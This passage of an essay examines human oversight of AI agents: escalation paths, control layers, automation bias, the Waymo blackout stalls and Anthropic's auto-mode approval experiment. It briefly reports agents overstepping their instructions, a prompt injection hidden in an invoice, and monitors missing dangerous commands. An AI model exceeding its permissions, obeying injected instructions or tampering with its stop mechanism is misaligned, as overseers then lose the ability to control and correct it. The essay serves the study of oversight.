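where each *C* is the set of things that one party may do. The agent may do only what appears in every set.

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a plumber's invoice to change the bank details on a claim. If the manager never gave the agent permission to change bank details, the control layer blocks the change, without anyone having to detect the trick or explain why the agent followed the instruction.

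This protection does not cover actions the agent is authorized to take. The insurer allowed the agent to refuse claims, so a wrongful refusal passes every check, and only someone who looks at the evidence will stop it. The design is also new, and Tallam has tested the core of the decision engine but not yet the whole system on a benchmark with live agents.

### Reasons that an outsider can check

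Zhu, Lu and Ding argue in *AI and Ethics* that humans can meaningfully oversee an AI system without an accurate account of how the model works inside, which they call *internal reasoning faithfulness*. They distinguish the AI's *operative agency*, its capacity to carry out a task, from the human's *evaluative agency*, the capacity to verify, steer or replace the result. Evaluative agency, they argue, requires only *external reasoning faithfulness*, meaning reasons that agree with criteria set outside the system and with what human experts understand. They consider such reasons often preferable to a view of the model's internals.

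A blog post on an earlier version of their work, *AI human oversight*, illustrates this with a chess program. A list of the program's calculations would be no use to a player, but any good player can assess a reason like "I moved there to control the centre and put pressure on the knight", whether or not anything like it happened inside the program.

Such reasons might be preferable because people can check and dispute them. If the reason in the agent's file is "the policy excludes gradual damage, and the invoice mentions corrosion", the manager can compare the first half with the policy and ask a plumber about the second. A colleague can check her work, and the customer can dispute it. None of them could do this with a printout of the model's weights.

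Zhu and colleagues also rely on the *solve–verify asymmetry*, their term for the fact that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. For example, an agent might search sixty pages of policy for the clause that applies, and the manager then has to read only that clause. Zhu and colleagues would design outputs so that people can check them without redoing the task.

However, as *AI human oversight* points out, a system may produce in seconds something that takes a person hours to verify. Omissions are particularly hard for the claims manager to check. She can quickly confirm that the invoice mentions corrosion, but she may have to read the whole file to be sure that the agent didn't overlook a document in the customer's favour. The saving is therefore largest when the decision depends on a few facts that can be found in the file, and smallest when it depends on nothing having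 been left out.

The term "external reasoning faithfulness" is also a little unfortunate, since the blog post uses it as another name for plausibility. An agent that refused claims because of the customer's postcode could cite a sound clause and a true fact in every refusal letter, and each letter would pass the manager's check.

So "sufficient" seems right for deciding a single case but too strong for overseeing an agent over months. Good reasons can justify a refusal without showing how the agent will treat the next customer. To learn that, the insurer has to compare many decisions or look inside the model. Liming Zhu's own slides for Australia's national science agency, *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making* (2025), combine external reasons with continuous monitoring and human audits of selected cases, and warn of AI reasoning that is plausible but flawed.

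### The parts of an escalation path

Someone still has to make sure the manager sees the right refusal, with the right papers, while she can do something about it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a July statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, the report's tenth principle, on human oversight, calls for structured human decisions at defined points. The organisation using the agent chooses those points according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and the developer builds the means for the agent to pause and ask.

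An escalation path begins with a trigger. Singapore's framework for agents, which the Consensus cites, lists four kinds: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user sets. For the insurer, these might be a very large claim, a payment to a new account, a refusal unlike last week's decision on a similar claim, and an instruction never to refuse a customer who has no working heating. None of these triggers requires knowing the agent's reasons. The agent's uncertainty can also be a trigger if the agent is reasonably good at recognising it.

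A trigger also needs something to enforce it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates governance, which determines what should happen, from orchestration, which controls what may happen now. A rule in the insurer's handbook is governance and can't stop a letter from going out, so the insurer also needs a program between the agent and the mail server to hold the letter.

The trigger's timing affects what the reviewer can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the manager approves the plan "check the policy, then reply to the customer", she hasn't meaningfully approved this refusal. Tallam would let the control layer step in at seven points, from forming the plan to writing the record.

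Escalation to a human is only one of six responses in that design. The control layer can also pause the agent, narrow its powers, modify the details of an action, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back a completed action. If the only problem is that the plumber's report is missing, the agent can wait for it without adding to the manager's workload.

While she decides, the agent needs a *safe state*, a condition that can last until she answers. A refusal letter can safely wait as an unsent draft, but a payment can't safely wait half-completed, so the agent has to pause before the first step that other people will act on. Interruptibility, another principle in the Singapore Consensus, also requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the mechanism that stops it.

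The reviewer should receive enough information to decide without repeating the agent's work. The manager needs the customer's request, the exact letter the agent proposes to send, the evidence, the alternatives, and the reason the case came to her. That reason should be specific enough to show her where to look, such as "Unusual refusal: we paid a similar claim last week" rather than "please review."

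The evidence should include the original invoice as well as the agent's summary, because the summary can repeat the agent's mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that a human in the loop is a solution only if she can see into the loop independently. Original documents also reveal faults that have nothing to do with the model's inner workings. In one example from *AI human oversight*, a doctor sees from the record that a system used a two-year-old blood test even though the patient's chart had new results.

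It also seems sensible to include the agent's assumptions in the manager's file, where "I have taken corrosion to mean a slow leak" might be the most useful line. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An insurer could use such a layout to save reviewers' time, but shouldn't count on it to improve their decisions.

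The person reviewing a decision needs real alternatives. If the manager can only approve or reject the refusal, she has no good answer when half the damage came from the burst and half from an older leak. Some agent platforms already offer more options. According to the Singapore Consensus, LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can then change the action's details or add information.

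The next part is *who receives the case*. Reviewers need knowledge of the system, the ability to intervene, time to assess the outputs and authority to challenge them, according to a commentary on medical AI summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Passi and Singh also require the first two. The insurer's most junior clerk might have the time but lack the other three. A dispute about pipes should go to someone who knows pipes, and that person must be able to pay the claim without permission from the person whose budget it comes out of.

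The time limit should depend on how much harm waiting would do. A customer with a hole in her ceiling can perhaps wait two days, while a car stopped at a junction can wait only seconds. When the limit passes, the case can move to a deputy, but the deputy may also be unavailable, so the path needs a default action for when nobody answers.

Tallam makes the system *fail closed*, meaning an action goes ahead only if every part of the control layer that applies to it has positively done its job. That is a good default for a payment to a stranger, but it works less well for an insurance customer, because the insurer keeps the money if nobody looks at her claim. A fairer default would take a small, useful step, such as paying for a temporary repair while the claim waits. No default should treat a lack of response as approval for an action that nobody can undo.

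The last part is the *record*, which should show what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, and who decided, when and why. *AI human oversight* recommends logging the moment when control actually passed to a named person, so that nobody can later dispute whether the machine or the human made the decision. The insurer should also record what happened afterwards, such as a customer's successful appeal, next to the manager's signature. Otherwise, it won't know how often she was right to disagree with the agent.

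### Stakes, reversibility and the timing of review

A rough formula helps to decide which actions need approval beforehand, which need monitoring, and which can wait for later review. For one mistaken action,

*total harm = d × t + r*

where *d* is the harm per day while the mistake stands, *t* is the number of days until someone corrects it, and *r* is the harm that remains after the correction. Monitoring and quick review make *t* smaller. They do nothing about *r*, which only a check before the action, or a limit on what the agent may do, can reduce.

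A payment to a fraudster is nearly all *r*, and a wrongful refusal is mostly *d × t*. Applied to the insurer, the formula gives something like this:

| What the agent does | What happens if it is wrong | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a clearer photograph | The customer loses a day | Later, in a sample |
| Pays a small claim | The insurer loses a small sum | Later, in a sample |
| Refuses a claim | The customer goes without repairs until someone notices | Within a day or two |
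| Sends hundreds of letters after a storm | The same mistake reaches more customers every hour | During the work, with the power to stop it |
| Pays a large sum into a new account | The money may be gone within hours | Before the payment |

Commercial agents already do something similar. The Singapore Consensus describes three levels in Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser: it asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

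Whether an action is reversible depends on what other people do in response, as well as on the software. The insurer can withdraw a refusal in a minute, but a customer who has already borrowed money for the repair still owes the interest. Design can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. An insurer that holds every large payment for 24 hours can cancel mistaken ones, so it can replace some approvals with review during the delay.

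Grading each action separately can miss harm that accumulates over several. The insurer's agent might ask a customer for five more documents, one at a time. Each request is harmless and easy to take back, but after the fifth she may give up on her claim. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that watching every step defeats the purpose of using an agent, while loose review afterwards misses failures that build up along the way. One remedy is for the control layer to track what the agent has already done. In Tallam's design, an agent that has read confidential material can lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session, even though either action would be fine alone. The insurer could similarly set a trigger for the third request to the same customer.

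The Singapore Consensus would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable if reviewers examined the cases behind the agent's good record, because approvals given without reading are poor grounds for giving it more freedom.

Even if some opacity is acceptable, some systems may be too opaque to use yet. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* requires that people be able to state an agent's goals and limits in terms of reasons, check its course of action against them, and change individual considerations. The paper recommends postponing the use of any high-risk system that cannot meet these conditions until it can.

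### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has used an escalation path on a scale that few claims departments will reach. Its cars ask remote staff for confirmation in some situations. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 severely strained this arrangement. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

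Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Occasionally, a car also requests a "confirmation check" to make sure its choice is the safest. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. In some cases, the delayed answers added to the congestion.

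The trigger made sense for a single car. A dark traffic light is unusual, a mistake at a junction can kill someone, and a collision can't be reversed, so by the previous section's reasoning the car should get approval beforehand. Waymo also says it set up these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

The weak part was the safe state, which was to stop. A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one, and one car waiting half a minute at a junction does little harm. But when many cars wait on the same few streets, they become obstacles. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were even blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then have to free one car before another could move, which is difficult for a remote-assistance system that treats each car as a separate case.

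The default had the same weakness. Unlike a payment that fails closed and stays in the bank, a car that does nothing still occupies the road. An empty taxi that has had no answer after a minute should probably leave the junction and park out of the way, if its software judges that it can do so safely. As the outage went on, Waymo did something similar with its whole fleet, pausing service in the area, telling the cars to pull over and bringing them back to their depots in waves.

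Longer queues may not account for every stopped car. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with their remote staff. In its explanation, Waymo mentions the backlog but not lost connections. Extra staff can shorten a queue but cannot answer a request that never arrives, so a car needs a default action it can carry out alone.

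Some details of what happened are still not public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative told the state commission investigating the outage that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. In later comments to the commission, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, listed three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, along with long waits for emergency dispatchers seeking help. The city acknowledged that its records could not give a complete picture. These comments come from an interested party and are not the commission's findings, but together with Waymo's admission they make it hard to doubt that stalled cars obstructed emergency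 crews.

### When many cases escalate at once

The power cut illustrates a serious objection to the middle view. An escalation path may work every day for years and then fail when people need it most, because all copies of a system have trouble with the same unusual event at the same time. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in handling a surge of requests.

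Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, since an organisation that staffs for its busiest day will pay most of them to sit idle on other days. It can do more by treating a surge of similar escalations as a single event. After a hard frost bursts pipes all over a city, an AI agent might escalate two thousand claims with the word "corrosion" in the invoice to an insurer's manager. She could decide once how the policy applies to old pipes that burst in a frost and let the agent apply her ruling, which would leave her time for the claims that differ. A mistake in her ruling would affect two thousand customers, so it deserves more care than a decision on a single claim, and probably a second opinion.

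Waymo chose a version of this remedy. It began to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests. This will shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check that the company once thought necessary. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote staff told a car not to go. If they almost always said yes, the check was mostly a delay, but if they stopped even a few dangerous crossings, the cars need some other protection. Waymo reports how many dark signals its cars crossed, but not how often a human disagreed with a car.

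Somebody also has to monitor the escalation path itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, extends oversight from intervention in individual cases to the system as a whole. For a fleet or a claims department, this includes having someone who sees the queue growing and has the authority to stop new work, as Waymo did when it paused its service. The organisation should rehearse that decision too. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Success in small outages is weak evidence that an escalation path will work in a large one, just as a model's score in one hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

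### When a path becomes an excuse

Critics can also object that an escalation path gives organisations a reason to stop explaining. Once the insurer can point to a manager who reviews refusals, it has less incentive to find out why its agent refuses claims, and it can blame the manager if something goes wrong. Zhu mentions people who always want a human "liability sponge", and lists ways oversight can exist on paper but fail in practice. For example, a company may name an accountable person who has no real control, or offer appeals through a process that cannot handle them.

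The objection is strongest where the opacity is a choice. Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, although counting them requires no theory of neural networks. An insurer might likewise have an agent handle an entire claim when a short list of rules could make the final decision. In both cases a fuller explanation is available, and having a human reviewer does not justify withholding it.

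Defenders of the middle view can accept this with little change to their position. Their argument concerns the part of a decision that nobody can yet explain, so they can ask organisations to show that they have documented the rest. The manager's file could state which reasons for the proposed refusal the insurer knows, which it doesn't know, and why not. If the vendor won't disclose the reasons, the insurer would need to raise that in the next contract negotiation, and if its own staff can't read the logs, it would need to train them. The insurer would be justified in relying on the escalation path instead of an explanation only if nobody could determine the reasons from the model, and it would need to check this again as methods improve.

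The records from an escalation path can also make an agent less opaque. If reviewers overturn nine out of ten refusals that mention corrosion, the insurer learns something about its agent that no single case would have revealed, and its engineers know where to look. Critics can fairly object if the insurer files those records but never reads them.

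## The case that human oversight fails as it is usually arranged

Sceptics about human oversight doubt that the person at the end of the escalation path will catch the system's mistakes. The claims manager may have the right papers, two days to decide and the authority to pay, and still approve a refusal she should have stopped, because people are poor at checking machines that are usually right. Some sceptics think her approval does harm, because it lets the insurer use a worse agent than it would otherwise risk using and lets everyone else blame her for the agent's mistakes.

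### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Much of the argument is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed process plants and aircraft in which engineers had automated normal operation and kept a human operator for emergencies. Bainbridge noticed that designers who distrust the operator still leave him the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

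Studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Taking over from an automated system is hard because unused skills fade, and an emergency calls for more skill than usual. The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A manager who opens an escalated file late on a Friday afternoon has had no similar time to prepare.

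Bainbridge also objects in principle to asking a person whether a computer's decisions are acceptable when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than that person. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The objection is serious for a system that reads scans better than the radiologist who checks it. It matters less for the insurer, which bought its agent mainly for speed and whose manager probably knows more about leaking pipes than the agent does.

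The attention problem affects both. If one refusal in 200 is wrong and the manager reviews 40 a day, she will see about one wrong refusal a week among 199 correct ones. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

### What professionals do with a machine's advice

Experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

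*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects similar evidence from public services. Observers of a live facial recognition system in London found that police officers believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges often make the opposite mistake and overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, so more people stay in jail. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A belief that the tool underrates danger could explain the extra detentions, but not the racial difference. People can therefore reject good advice as well as follow bad advice, so a high rate of overrides doesn't prove that oversight works.

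Green's own evidence includes an exception. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a family screening tool that scores reports of possible child neglect, and they overrode many of its errors. A likely reason is that they had other information about the family to compare with the score. The judge has no such check on a prediction about the next two years. Still, the Detroit police could have compared the photograph with the man, so having the means to check isn't enough if nobody uses them.

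Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some require that a person keep discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Policies in the third group usually call for overseers to be able to override the system, to understand it, and to avoid relying on it too much. Green objects that people often override systems badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

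### Approving a coding agent's commands

The largest test of approval for agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, a rate it attributed to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

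A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. The same users' 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more informative. They may simply have more opinions about plans, but they clearly don't approve everything. At some point, 62% of users had also switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

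To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

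Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether the agent may act. The model blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the model allowed. Together they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, so adding a human to the machine check would have stopped six more, and 110 would still have got past both.

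These results are somewhat less convincing because Anthropic benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, and because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing at stake. An engineer guarding her own company's database would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

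The machine check is not a full substitute either. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the model missed 17%. The company said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who examined every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The experiment is good evidence against frequent routine approvals, but we can learn little from it about a specialist who sees three cases a day.

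The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning, because Anthropic didn't want that reasoning to lead it to a bad decision. It can therefore judge an action without the agent's explanation, which is relevant to systems that can be only partly explained.

### Losing the skill that oversight needs

The best-known evidence on *deskilling*, the loss of skill through reliance on a machine, comes from Polish hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795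 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed in the same months, such as workload, may have caused it. The study also can't show whether the skill comes back with practice. And the doctors were using AI to help with their own work, which is not quite the same as supervising an agent.

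*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends the worry to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". On this view, people who spend their days approving an agent's work do less of the searching, doubting and comparing that would let them catch its mistakes. As they tire, they fall back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Hasty approvals can also mislead the agent's developers if approvals are used as a training signal.

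The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that people assess the results a search engine returns, but must authorise the actions an agent takes, often faster than they can follow. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation is impossible. Much of the direct evidence consists of self-reports and short studies, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which has little to do with reviewing. Anthropic's experiment provides good evidence for the decline within a session. The case for a decline over years in people who oversee agents rests mostly on analogy with older kinds of automation and with the colonoscopy study.

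The analogy does point to a loss of skill that appears late. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. The insurer's manager spent years settling claims before the agent arrived. Her successor may have spent those years approving what the agent wrote, and nobody will notice the difference in skill until an unusual claim arrives.

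### Responsibility without the means

When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that builders rely on users in this way to keep agents safe without giving them what the job requires. In one of their examples, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it to check the answer would take about half an hour.

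Checking only the answer can fail as well. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

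If a mistake gets through, the person nearest to it tends to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology, even though she had little control over it.

Elish's main case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a filter that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

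Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to blaming only them. Her more recent example, the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, is similar. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but it also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided not to charge the company. She could have watched the road, but Uber had given her the job that Bainbridge said nobody can do for more than half an hour.

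Green thinks oversight rules spread this arrangement. An agency that couldn't otherwise defend a faulty algorithm can point to a human who makes the final decision. When harm follows, the blame shifts from the leaders who bought the tool to the clerk who used it. He sees this pattern in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. Green argues that if the score never changes a sentence, using it is pointless, and if it does, the judge's independence can't be the safeguard.

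He similarly argues that if officials expect staff to override a tool often because it is inaccurate, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for a tool that is wrong in ordinary cases, but it is too strict for one that does badly only on a few recognisable kinds of case, because an agency can send those cases to people from the start.

### What European law asks of the overseer

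The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, the rule has the gap Green describes, because an insurer could avoid it by having someone click "approve".

The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say the other was responsible, and the applicant would lose her protection.

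The court considered what determines the result in practice, not who signs. The same reasoning might apply to an insurer whose manager approves nearly every refusal her agent proposes. However, SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and the court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. To show that its manager really decides, an insurer will need evidence of what she examined and how often she disagreed with the agent.

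The EU AI Act puts more weight on the overseer's abilities. Under Article 14, the provider (the developer) of a high-risk system must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

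The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. At the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the Act gives little detail on technical design, so the provider largely decides which measures are appropriate. The Act doesn't require private end users to oversee anything.

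Sceptics can accept nearly all of this list and still doubt the result. Green's evidence on training suggests that being aware of automation bias does not ensure that people resist it. The Act is better than many of the policies Green surveyed in one respect, because it gives duties to the developer and the employer as well as to the person overseeing the system.

The EU's Omnibus law of 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The list includes insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so an agent that settles household claims probably falls outside Article 14.

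### Remedies, and how well they work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects several remedies, the simplest of which is deliberate friction. For example, the manager might have to write down her own view of a claim before she sees the agent's proposal, so that it can't anchor her. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first than when it only gave an explanation, but they liked the interfaces that made them think first least. If there were friction at every step, people would probably just click through it, so it makes sense to save it for a few decisions, such as the plans that Claude Code's users did examine.

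Breaks and rotation address fatigue. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a good reason to keep sessions short, but Anthropic didn't test whether rest restores the higher rate. Even if it does, 17% is a weak safeguard.

Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. The insurer could have its staff settle every twentieth claim from scratch, without seeing the agent's work. This would use up some of the time the agent saves. It would also give the insurer independent decisions to compare with the agent's, which may be worth the extra staff time even if the effect on skill is small. The colonoscopy study gives a reason to try this but didn't test it.

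A planted error is a known mistake that the organisation puts in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment used this method, which is the most direct way to learn whether a check works. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it and do the work twice. The insurer can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that tests exist, revealing each one straight afterwards, and keeping them out of the agent's error statistics. It also needs to plant enough errors to measure performance reliably. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, so results for a whole team are more useful than a ranking of individuals. The paper also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use against the staff it is supposed to help.

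None of this helps a reviewer who stands to lose by saying no. The paper recommends that the person who approves an agent's work should not gain from the approval, and that employers drop output targets that penalize careful reading. The evidence comes mostly from accidents such as Three Mile Island, where cost-cutting had affected the work long before the operators made their mistakes. The recommendation is still easy to accept, because an employer who requires a manager to clear forty files by five o'clock is in effect telling the manager not to read them.

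Passi and Singh put more of the burden on builders and deployers. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and should show a few signs that matter for the task instead of everything. In the fly laboratory, one researcher used a plot of the left and right legs. The legs move in turn when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. The plot is quick to read, but it can still look plausible if the agent shifts every label by one video frame.

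Deployers should secure access to the vendor's logs before anything goes wrong, define what counts as an incident, and name who may halt the agent.

Green would move the decision even earlier, by requiring a public agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The process would be slow, and a private insurer has no obvious public to consult. But the insurer could adopt the evidence requirement now, by testing its reviewers with planted errors before it lets the agent refuse claims.

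### When a poor check is better than none

The natural reply to the sceptics is that even 13.6% helps. If the agent is going to refuse claims anyway, a manager who catches one bad refusal in seven still spares some customers. Bainbridge's tradition also offers support for human involvement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. The manager's call to the plumber about the corroded pipe is an example of useful variability, since no rule required it.

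Whether the reply succeeds depends partly on how much harm the reviewer does by overturning correct decisions. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong. A manager who catches 13.6% of the errors corrects about seven of them. If she also overturns 1% of the 950 sound refusals, she makes nine or ten new mistakes, so fewer decisions are correct overall. The insurer may still be right to keep her, because paying a few claims it didn't owe does less harm than leaving seven households without repairs. A judge who overrules a sound recommendation to release someone does much more harm than an insurer who pays a claim it didn't owe. A weak reviewer is therefore safest when she can only make decisions milder, for instance by stopping refusals but not payments.

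The other condition is that the organisation would use the same agent without her. If 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong and she catches 13.6% of those errors, about 4.3% of decisions remain wrong. But if her presence reassures the insurer enough to accept an agent with an error rate of 5.8%, about 5% remain wrong, the same as with the better agent and no reviewer. At 6%, customers are worse off. Even a little false security can therefore cancel the benefit of a weak check. This makes Green's second objection strong, because he compares a flawed tool plus a human with a better tool or no tool, while defenders of weak checks compare that combination with the same tool left alone.

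The defender's comparison is right in an emergency, or when the system is already in use and nobody will withdraw it. Green's comparison is better when an organisation is still deciding whether to let an agent refuse claims. A reviewer should count for very little in that decision if nobody has measured what share of errors they catch.

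## How much of an agent's decision can be explained today

A reviewer who misses most of an agent's mistakes might catch more of them if she knew why the agent acted. She can often get all the explanation she needs for a model that scores the rows of a table, but much less for an agent that reads invoices and letters and then writes a refusal.

People who say that some of an agent's decisions will stay partly unexplained could mean that no method is good enough yet, or that no method ever could be. Researchers have plenty of evidence that today's methods fall short, but very little that every future method must.

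### Models that read tables

Rudin argued that institutions rarely need an opaque model for structured data, and the idea is an old one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, by then more than 15 years old, in which simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

Newer interpretable models do better. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven of them with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tables. The seven were *generalized additive models*, which calculate a contribution from each column separately and add the contributions up:

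*score = f₁(age of policy) + f₂(size of claim) + f₃(earlier claims) + …*

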